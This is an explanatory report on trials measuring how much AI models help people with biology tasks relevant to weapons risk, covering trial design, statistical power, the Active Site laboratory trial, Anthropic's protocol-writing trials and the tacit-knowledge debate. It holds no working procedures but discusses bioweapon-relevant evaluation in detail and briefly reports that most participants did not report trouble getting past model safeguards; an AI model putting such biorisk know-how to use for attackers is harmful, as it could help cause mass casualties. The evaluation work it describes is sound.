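Completing the whole task is the outcome closest to harm, but if few people complete it, the trial can detect only very large effects. Differences in partial progress are easier to detect, but they may overstate the danger if people who get further still fail at the end. Active Site made completion its main outcome and also set a milestone for each task. The milestones came too late in the tasks to distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had barely begun, so Hong and colleagues also broke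 four of the tasks into smaller steps. Reporting both kinds of outcome is sensible if the researchers choose the main one before they see the data.

Volunteers in an uplift trial can't be blinded, or kept unaware of who is in which group, because they know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Those who expect AI to help may try harder, and those without it may lose interest, which would inflate the measured uplift. Researchers can at least blind the people who mark the work. At Active Site, two coordinators collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them. Blinding markers matters even more for written plans, where they might recognise a chatbot's style.

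Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, the main outcome and the analysis in advance, with a date that outsiders can check. Active Site's result for one task, growing cells, shows why this is needed. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold when Hong and colleagues counted everyone (P = 0.059), but met it when they counted only people who had attended almost every session (P = 0.025). Without a registered plan, researchers could have chosen either analysis after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues had registered a main analysis that included everyone and treated dropouts as failures. This is safer because people may drop out for reasons connected with the tool they were given.

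The team registered the full statistical plan after the trial had begun, and lowered the success threshold for one task after the laboratory work had ended. It did both before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, so these decisions could hardly have favoured one group. Publishing a detailed plan can be dangerous if it describes hazardous work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep such plans in restricted registries, where independent reviewers could check them before data collection begins.

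### How long the trial runs

A short trial can miss the benefit of AI on tasks that take weeks of trial and error. It might also overstate the benefit if the model only helps people start faster and the control group would catch up later. Longer trials are closer to a real attempt but lose more participants and allow more leaks. Active Site scheduled 39 four-hour sessions, and 128 of the 153 volunteers attended at least 35 of them.

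In long trials, the model can also change without any announcement, a difficulty Paskov and colleagues consider specific to language models. One team they interviewed noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing far more requests. The usual advice is to fix one version for the whole trial. Active Site instead added new models as their developers released them, including GPT-5 around the sixth week. This was closer to what an attacker would do, and it treated everyone in the group alike, but the result describes a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

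### What a trial of this size can detect

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% with models. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a difference that large 90% of the time. The tasks were much harder than the team expected, and only 6.6% of the control group completed all three.

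At that lower rate, how much would models have to help for the trial to have 80% power? In the normal approximation, the two true success rates must satisfy

p₁ − p₀ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

Here p₀ is the success rate without the model, p₁ the rate with it, and n the number of people in each group. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.066, n = 77 and p₁ = 0.20, the square root is 0.054 and the right-hand side is 0.133, almost exactly the difference between 0.20 and 0.066. So success with the model would have to reach about 20%, three times the control group's rate. Hong and colleagues used an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts and needs a somewhat larger effect.

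By the same approximation, the trial would have detected a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, only about 40% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 250 people per group. The 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take about 440.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so it shows which effects a non-significant result excludes. The risk ratio in Active Site's trial was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range excludes a tripling or anything larger, but it includes a doubling, no effect and a halving. The trial would not have been sure to detect a tripling, but it could exclude one because the group with models happened to do slightly worse. If five people in each group had succeeded, the upper end of the interval would have been about 3.

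Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers follow a null result with an equivalence test. The researchers state beforehand how large an uplift they would tolerate, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. Choosing this limit requires a judgement about safety, because it can't be derived from statistics alone. Active Site's main result would pass the test with a limit of five and fail with a limit of two.

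Even a precise result applies only to the conditions of the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence in which researchers must name the people, the task, the AI access, the comparison and the period. Researchers using it for the Active Site trial would report that, among 153 laboratory novices over eight weeks, completion of the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with access to mid-2025 models than with the internet alone. They would also give the confidence interval and state that any wider claim needs more evidence.

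### Most published studies are smaller

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the published studies in January 2026, shortly before Active Site's results came out, and criticised them for small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Their table lists nine evaluations, five of them by Anthropic. Four have no reported sample size, and only one has public data. In the studies that compared separate groups and reported their size, each group had four to 25 people or teams. The table lists seven of the nine as comparisons between groups and doesn't identify which studies lacked a control, so the criticism about missing controls is harder to check.

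Laboratory studies before Active Site's were even smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, lists two, with eight and ten participants. With five people per group and no successes in the control group, at least four of the five people using AI would have to succeed for a one-sided exact test to reach significance at the 5% level. A study that small can reveal practical problems with a design, but it provides little assurance that a model gives no uplift.

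Secrecy is also a problem. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that company reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Secrecy limited the interview study too, since only one of its 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

Some researchers think uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempt to run volunteers through a test protocol, and concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's work. Detailed records do help explain a result, and Active Site kept chat logs and search histories for that purpose.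 But companies do make yes-or-no decisions about releases and safeguards, and they can't learn how often the model would help from a detailed description of ten people.

### Novices or experts

Researchers also disagree about whom to test. One argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. A country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with biology doctorates, would then have about 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would have a biology doctorate. For the two groups to cause equally many successful attacks, each willing biologist would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each willing novice. Novices are also easier to recruit, and a simple limit on laboratory experience makes them similar enough for a fair comparison.

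Critics reply that experts would reach dangerous ability first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they can benefit from a model long before a beginner can. Developers who wait until novices succeed in trials may miss the period in which people with some training became dangerous. History also casts doubt on the assumption of equal motivation. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. An expert's attack might also do more damage.

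The critics seem right about timing, but full experts may not be the best people to test either, because some can already do the dangerous work and a model could add little. People with a biology degree and a few gaps in their practical knowledge far outnumber experts and can use a model's advice better than novices can. A trial with them would probably give an earlier warning than another trial with novices.

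Trials of expert teams doing original research are harder to run. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site study, describes the obstacles in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems: expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and hazardous research needs closer oversight. Experts are also expensive. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

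Experts also differ widely in skill, so two small random groups may be unequal from the start. A crossover design reduces this problem by having each person do one task with the model and a similar task without it, with half the participants starting in each condition. If participants' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of r, a crossover needs (1 − r)/2 as many people as a trial with separate groups. With r = 0.6, 30 experts would give the same precision as 150. But the two tasks must be equally difficult, and people who use the model first will remember things they learned from it, which would improve their later work without the model and make the uplift look smaller.

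### What a trial costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, while a trial needs new volunteers. Righetti argues that the yearly costs are still closer than they look, because models beat most benchmarks within months, and those benchmarks can then no longer show that a model is worse than experts. That is a fair point about benchmarks used to rule out danger, though a benchmark that models have beaten still costs almost nothing to rerun.

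He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people's full attention for more than a year, and they spent much of that time designing tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting the same volunteers use an additional model adds little to the total. But measuring that model's effect separately would require another group of people. A trial with 500 people would be large enough to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, it would cost about $6.2 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because the fixed costs wouldn't grow with the number of volunteers.

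## What have the biology trials found, and did benchmarks predict it?

Trials of AI uplift in biology have had very different results depending on the task. Novices who answered questions and did computer exercises with AI models in 2025 were far more accurate than novices with only the internet. Novices who spent eight weeks in a laboratory with models of the same generation did a little better on most tasks, but were no more likely to complete the whole job.

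### Written plans

In two 2024 studies, volunteers planned a biological attack on paper. At RAND, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 36 people work in small teams, with either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those of the internet-only teams, and plans written with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The teams used ordinary public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals, so the models' safeguards partly explain the null result.

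OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. The experts' larger gains fit the argument that people who know a field can make better use of a model, but with about 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

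Not every small study found a positive trend. In a 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists had to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without one, partly because its invented claims misled them.

Most of the later planning trials come from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six companies it assessed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

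*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the uplift in Anthropic's acquisition trials as notable, and as one reason for the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model, the company also relied on expert testing and a range of automated tests, and could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic later explained that it was concerned about the model helping people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds. With only eight to ten people per group, the trials were unlikely to settle by themselves whether it could.

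Anthropic then tested people with more training. It asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. In one such trial, run in 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control group.

In 2026, Anthropic reported results for two newer models in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each participant had 16 hours to write a protocol. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the ten people in the Opus 4.5 trial. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol,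 and the best one had two critical failures.

These numbers are noisy. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours, which may have mattered, or the difference may be chance.

Some accounts of the Mythos Preview trial give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but the system card's text doesn't include those figures. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, says the chart of results also shows mean fractional scores, so 0.64 and 0.37 are probably shares of the available marks. If so, the group with the model earned about 1.7 times as many marks as the control group, but we can infer little from that about whether anyone's protocol would work.

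Anthropic's threshold for notable performance was an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol. This is a strange threshold, because an attacker needs only one protocol that works. The share of protocols without a critical failure would be a more useful measure. If each of the 18 possible failures occurred independently 10% of the time, the average would be 1.8 and about 15% of protocols would contain none. At the measured average of 4.3, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Flawless protocols may be more common than this, because real failures probably cluster, with some people making many and others few. Even someone with a flawless protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic acknowledges is difficult for experts too.

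Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the ones biologists wrote with the model's help, so the biologists seem to have added little.

In a separate trial, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group for this exercise, so the graders had to estimate the model's contribution from the finished plans. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. Several thought the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, though one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field.

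In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later release, urges Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants. That seems reasonable, since the largest group in the Mythos Preview trials had twelve people.

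### Questions and computer tasks

The largest measured gains come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions published in February 2026. Its 57 novices worked on questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI access could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

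Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large uplift.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. In one ABC-Bench coding task, the averages were 0.778 and 0.167. Models made a clear difference on all but one of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology design exercise, in which the group with models scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the method, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage because participants no longer had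 to find the information.

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who worked without AI. Novices using models outscored the experts on three of them, but on the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

Novices with models also did worse than the models alone on most benchmarks. On that molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so the exception may not mean much.

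Novices apparently lost part of the benefit by second-guessing the models. About 83% of those with access tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who overrules a more accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Novices with access were also overconfident, averaging only about 45% when they said they were 100% confident.

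Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice work in the study, alternating between tasks with and without models, so the sample is smaller than the hundreds of answers suggest. The researchers also conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication that they had difficulty getting past them. An absence of complaints is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly since many of the questions concerned ordinary biology that safeguards aren't meant to block.

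### In the laboratory

At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Even if o1 made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

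The result after a second attempt is unclear. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people in the control group eventually succeeded, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Four of the five people with o1 eventually succeeded. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

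Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift in the company's small laboratory study. All participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. If most of the control group can do a task, a model has little room to improve on it, so the result is weak evidence about whether models help with harder work. Hong and colleagues also cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute among the few earlier laboratory studies, which they describe as very small or short.

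By contrast, the tasks in Active Site's trial were harder than the organisers had expected. Of the 153 novices, nine completed all three core tasks: four of the 77 with models and five of the 76 with only the internet. The table gives the results for this main outcome and for each task, including a warm-up (accurate pipetting) and an extra task (RNA measurement).

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
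|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Active Site warns that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more participants with access to models had finished, the risk ratio would have risen from 0.79 to about 1.18, and journalists might have reported a slight benefit instead of none.

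Models helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without. Half of the people with models had finished this task by day 31, while the control group took until day 45 to reach that point, so the difference would have been larger in a shorter trial. Successful participants needed a median of three attempts with models and four without.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five in a single statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

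For completing all three core tasks, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was below 1. The estimate is higher because the analysis uses the better results on individual tasks to adjust the very small number of people who completed all three. That is a sensible way to get a best estimate from sparse data, but the team chose the method after seeing the results, so the estimate shouldn't count as a confirmed finding of uplift.

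The evidence that models helped is stronger for partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. In its own summary, Active Site counts the steps differently and reports 16 out of 17.

The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, like coin tosses, where 21 or more heads in 22 tosses would come up only about five times in a million. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to the later steps, and the same people worked on all four tasks. Hong and colleagues' analysis treats each task as one sequence and gives a probability of benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Models probably did help people get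 further, but whether they would have helped more people finish with a few more weeks is unknown.

### The same models on screen and at the bench

Benchmark results gave good reason to expect a large effect. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Active Site chose its models partly for their results on that test. But a benchmark score can't be converted into a specific amount of uplift, so it is hard to say how far the laboratory results fell short. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 27% of people with models and 12% of the control group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, is within the trial's 95% interval.

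A better comparison is between the two novice studies from February 2026. Both used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and both compared people who had models with people who had only the internet. In the on-screen study, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. In the laboratory study, it multiplied the odds of successfully growing cells, the core task with the most successes, by about 1.8. The participants and procedures differed in many ways, but differences in model generation can't explain much of that gap.

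Some of the gap comes from the all-or-nothing marking of the Virology Capabilities Test. For a question with seven independent statements, a score of 5.1% corresponds to about 65% accuracy on each statement, and a score of 27.7% to about 83%. Novices with models scored over five times as high on the test, but they may have been only about 1.3 times as accurate on each statement. That is close to the ratios for single tasks in the laboratory.

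However, making a virus also requires every step to succeed, so small gains at each step should compound there too. If models had made people 1.3 times as likely to succeed at each of the three core tasks, and success at each task were independent of the others, about 2.2 times as many people would have completed all three. The trial found no sign of such an increase, but it was too small to rule one out.

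The benchmarks also seem to have been a poor guide to which tasks models would help with. Active Site chose its models partly for their results on a DNA assembly benchmark, but assembling DNA was the only task on which the group with models had a lower success rate. The largest gain in percentage points was in growing cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. This is weak evidence, because the differences between tasks could be chance and participants couldn't attempt some tasks until they had completed others. One result slightly favours the benchmarks, since the only on-screen comparison with experts that novices with models lost was also in molecular biology.

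The most important question for release decisions is whether benchmarks can rank models by how much they help people. The laboratory trial can't show this, because all participants had access to the same models and switched freely between them. Anthropic's written trials allow a rough check. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 48.3% to 57.4%, and the average number of critical failures in people's protocols fell by about a third. But scores on two automated tests of longer virology tasks barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, so anyone relying on those two tests alone would have expected almost no improvement.

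Both models also scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's bar for notable performance, but people using them still wrote protocols that would fail. Two models and one written task are not enough to establish whether a benchmark predicts uplift. The evidence so far suggests that benchmarks correctly predicted that models would help, but greatly overstated how much they would help novices with physical work.

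### Too few people, too little practice, or older models?

The simplest explanation for the laboratory result is that the trial was too small, which explains why it didn't confirm a modest benefit but doesn't fully explain why it differs from the benchmarks. For growing cells, a standard calculation puts the 95% interval for the odds ratio at roughly 0.9 to 3.5. That excludes the 4.16 measured on screen, although the two intervals overlap between about 2.6 and 3.5. For completing all the core tasks, the trial excludes any ratio above 2.62. A larger trial might well find that models help by a factor of 1.5 or 2, but a fourfold gain would be surprising with the same models and similar people.

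Another possible explanation is that the volunteers didn't know how to use the models well. The screen study gives this some support, because its novices did worse than the models alone. But those novices still gained a great deal, despite being fairly unskilled users. Lack of practice therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless practice matters more in a laboratory than at a desk. It plausibly does, because a laboratory user has to describe what went wrong before a model can help.

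Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more experience of language models gained more from them when growing cells. They found no evidence of this, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (P = 0.12). But the volunteers rated their own experience, and occasional chatbot use is very different from months of using a model for laboratory work. The trial can't show what someone with months of such practice would achieve.

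General reasoning ability had a clearer effect. At the end of the trial, 127 participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth of the group) was associated with 1.9 times the odds of successfully growing cells, about the same increase as with access to the models. Results from a group of mostly undergraduates in the Boston area may therefore be a poor guide to attackers who are much more or less able. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that models helped stronger reasoners more than weaker ones, but they could check this for only one task.

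The age of the models can't explain the difference between the two studies, but it limits what either shows about current systems. For most of Active Site's trial, the newest models available were from the first half of 2025. Since then, Mythos Preview has reached 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with o3's 43.8%. Anthropic now makes models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available with safeguards, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because specialised biology tools and people's skill with AI are also improving.

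As of early October 2026, no one, including the UK's AI Security Institute, appears to have published a laboratory trial that uses models released in 2026. No published trial appears to test trained biologists at the bench either, although they are the group most likely to benefit first. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills, and Active Site has committed to repeating its trial. Until results from one of these studies are published, claims about what a 2026 model would add in a laboratory depend on written tasks and on extrapolation from a trial of 2025 models.

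## Why did the help fail, and can that make the next prediction better?

In Active Site's trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without them, but the success rates don't show why people failed. If they lacked manual skill, better models would probably add little, and the 2025 result would still be a reasonable guide. If the models gave them bad advice, the result went out of date as soon as the advice improved.

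To tell these explanations apart, researchers can test the steps by which a model is supposed to help. They identify the step where help should matter, check what people did there, and then change the supposed cause to see whether the outcome changes. Without this last test, the explanation stays uncertain, because someone who failed after bad advice might also have failed after good advice.

### Where people went wrong in assembling DNA

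*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reconstructed the volunteers' timelines and read their conversations with the models. The researchers first examined DNA assembly, the only task on which the group with models had a lower success rate than the control group.

Before starting the lab work for this task, volunteers had to choose compatible pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A language model should be useful here because the choice requires only the sequences and some reasoning, and a wrong choice ruins the later steps. The volunteers' choices were also fairly easy to check in their notebooks.

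Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and 12 made the right product. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which pieces of DNA each person had combined in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Hong and colleagues had originally counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, which made it look as if 44 people had a sound plan and failed at the physical work. That count included many people who had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct.

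| Stage | Original coding | Recoding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose or used the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate in the hands-on stage | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage. With the recoded figures, it is

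(60/77) × (29/60) × (12/29) = 12/77 ≈ 16%

The recoding leaves that total unchanged but moves many of the failures to an earlier stage. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, the original coding attributed four failures to the choice of DNA and 44 to lab work. After the recoding, 31 had a design that could not have worked, and 17 failed despite having a workable design.

The 41% is an upper estimate of how often the whole group would have succeeded by hand with a workable design, because the 29 people who got the design right may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. If the other 31 would all have failed at the bench even with a workable design, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. If they were equally careful and able, it would be 41%. But the 41% could also be too low, because the coding uses each person's last attempt, and some of the 29 may have found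 the right design late and had little time left to carry it out. Even if the 29 were typical, the sample is so small that the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 59%.

The wrong designs also don't prove that the models caused the failures, because a volunteer could have left out necessary information or ignored a correct answer. The transcripts do show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the original trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

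Explaining why the models made no difference is harder than explaining why their users failed. The control group also had to choose a design, using only the internet, and 18% of its members assembled the DNA. If they chose workable designs about as often as the people with models did, the models gave no net help with that choice. If they chose worse designs but carried out the assembly better, the models helped with the design but the advantage disappeared during assembly. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the same stage-by-stage counts for both groups.

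### Asking newer models for the same advice

Researchers can also use a transcript to put the same decision to a newer model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In their illustration, the older model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, and the newer one gets both right.

The older models also did much worse on low-quality prompts, and this could matter more than accuracy on well-written ones. Suppose that a third of novices write clear prompts and two thirds write vague ones, and that an older model gives good advice 95% of the time on clear prompts but only 50% of the time on vague ones. Its users would get good advice 65% of the time. A newer model that still scored 95% on clear prompts but reached 90% on vague ones would raise that to about 92%. A benchmark with only clear prompts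 would show no improvement.

Real novices' prompts are therefore valuable test material. Unlike the expert-written questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, they contain a beginner's omissions and misunderstandings.

The stage-by-stage counts also allow a rough prediction for the next trial. If a 2026 model led all 60 people who requested materials to a workable design, and 41% of them succeeded at the hands-on work, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would assemble the DNA. If the control group's success rate were again 18%, the risk ratio on this task would be about 1.75, compared with 0.85 in 2025. This is optimistic for the model because 41% is an upper estimate. Even so, a trial of the same size would have only about a 64% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

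This forecast is more useful than saying that newer models will help "more", because each part can turn out wrong separately. People might receive the right design but not follow it, or follow it but fail at the bench more often than expected from the 41% figure. A team that recorded its estimate for each stage in advance would learn which of its assumptions had failed, even if the final success rate matched the forecast.

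Replaying old prompts cannot show any of this by itself, because a better first answer from a newer model changes the rest of the conversation and might change the user's next mistake. Researchers also chose this decision partly because they expected that models could get it right. Progress on a reasoning problem with one checkable answer is weak evidence about how well a model can help someone grow cells, where it may have to judge a blurred photograph or a vague description.

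### How much of the barrier is in the hands?

The original coding had seemed to support a common argument against AI biorisk, which is that biology depends on tacit knowledge that no chatbot can supply. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, set out three kinds that researchers distinguish:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, or has written somewhere hard to find.
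- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise.

A language model can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. It may have absorbed a lot of weak tacit knowledge from scattered papers and forum posts. It can describe a hand movement but can't practise it for the user, and it could only partly replace a group of colleagues.

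The argument that tacit knowledge blocks novices is based on the many small judgements that laboratory work involves. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of moving liquid with a pipette, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before it works. Biological material can be fragile, concentrations have to be right, and a trace of contamination can multiply until it takes over a culture. A written instruction to work "gently" doesn't tell a beginner how gently. When the work fails, beginners may not find out why for weeks. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced.

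Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In an attempted anthrax attack before its attack on the Tokyo subway, the cult made several technical mistakes and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes this to inexperience with the particular steps, which is plausible. But because these people were trained, the example is better evidence about specialised judgement than about whether a novice can learn to use a pipette.

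Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, reply that critics treat skills of very different difficulty as one barrier. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
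| Adjusting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter the synthetic biology competition iGEM, and that some teenagers grow gene-edited bacteria at home. Many protocols also tolerate a fair amount of error. These examples show basic skill is common. But most degree students learn it with teachers, working equipment and several years of classes, so the examples are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

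Active Site's results are better evidence on that point, because its volunteers worked without a teacher. Within eight weeks, about four in five people in each group passed the accurate pipetting task, and 55% of the control group grew cells. This supports SecureBio's claim that people can learn basic techniques in weeks, at least in a well-equipped laboratory. But most people in both groups failed the harder tasks, so the results don't support the idea that basic techniques are enough for those.

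The reanalysis removes one piece of the sceptics' evidence but doesn't prove SecureBio's case. Choosing compatible pieces of DNA is explicit reasoning, so the 31 people with unworkable designs don't show that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But 17 of the 29 people with workable designs still failed, so the lab work could well have been a real barrier. Nelly Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, so it would be useful for researchers with no position in the dispute to repeat the recoding, preferably without knowing who had succeeded.

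A more direct test would give a random half of a new group the correct DNA pieces and method at the start. The main obstacle would have been the design if that half succeeded much more often than the others, and the bench work if it did no better. We can't tell which from the transcripts because nobody assigned good and bad designs at random.

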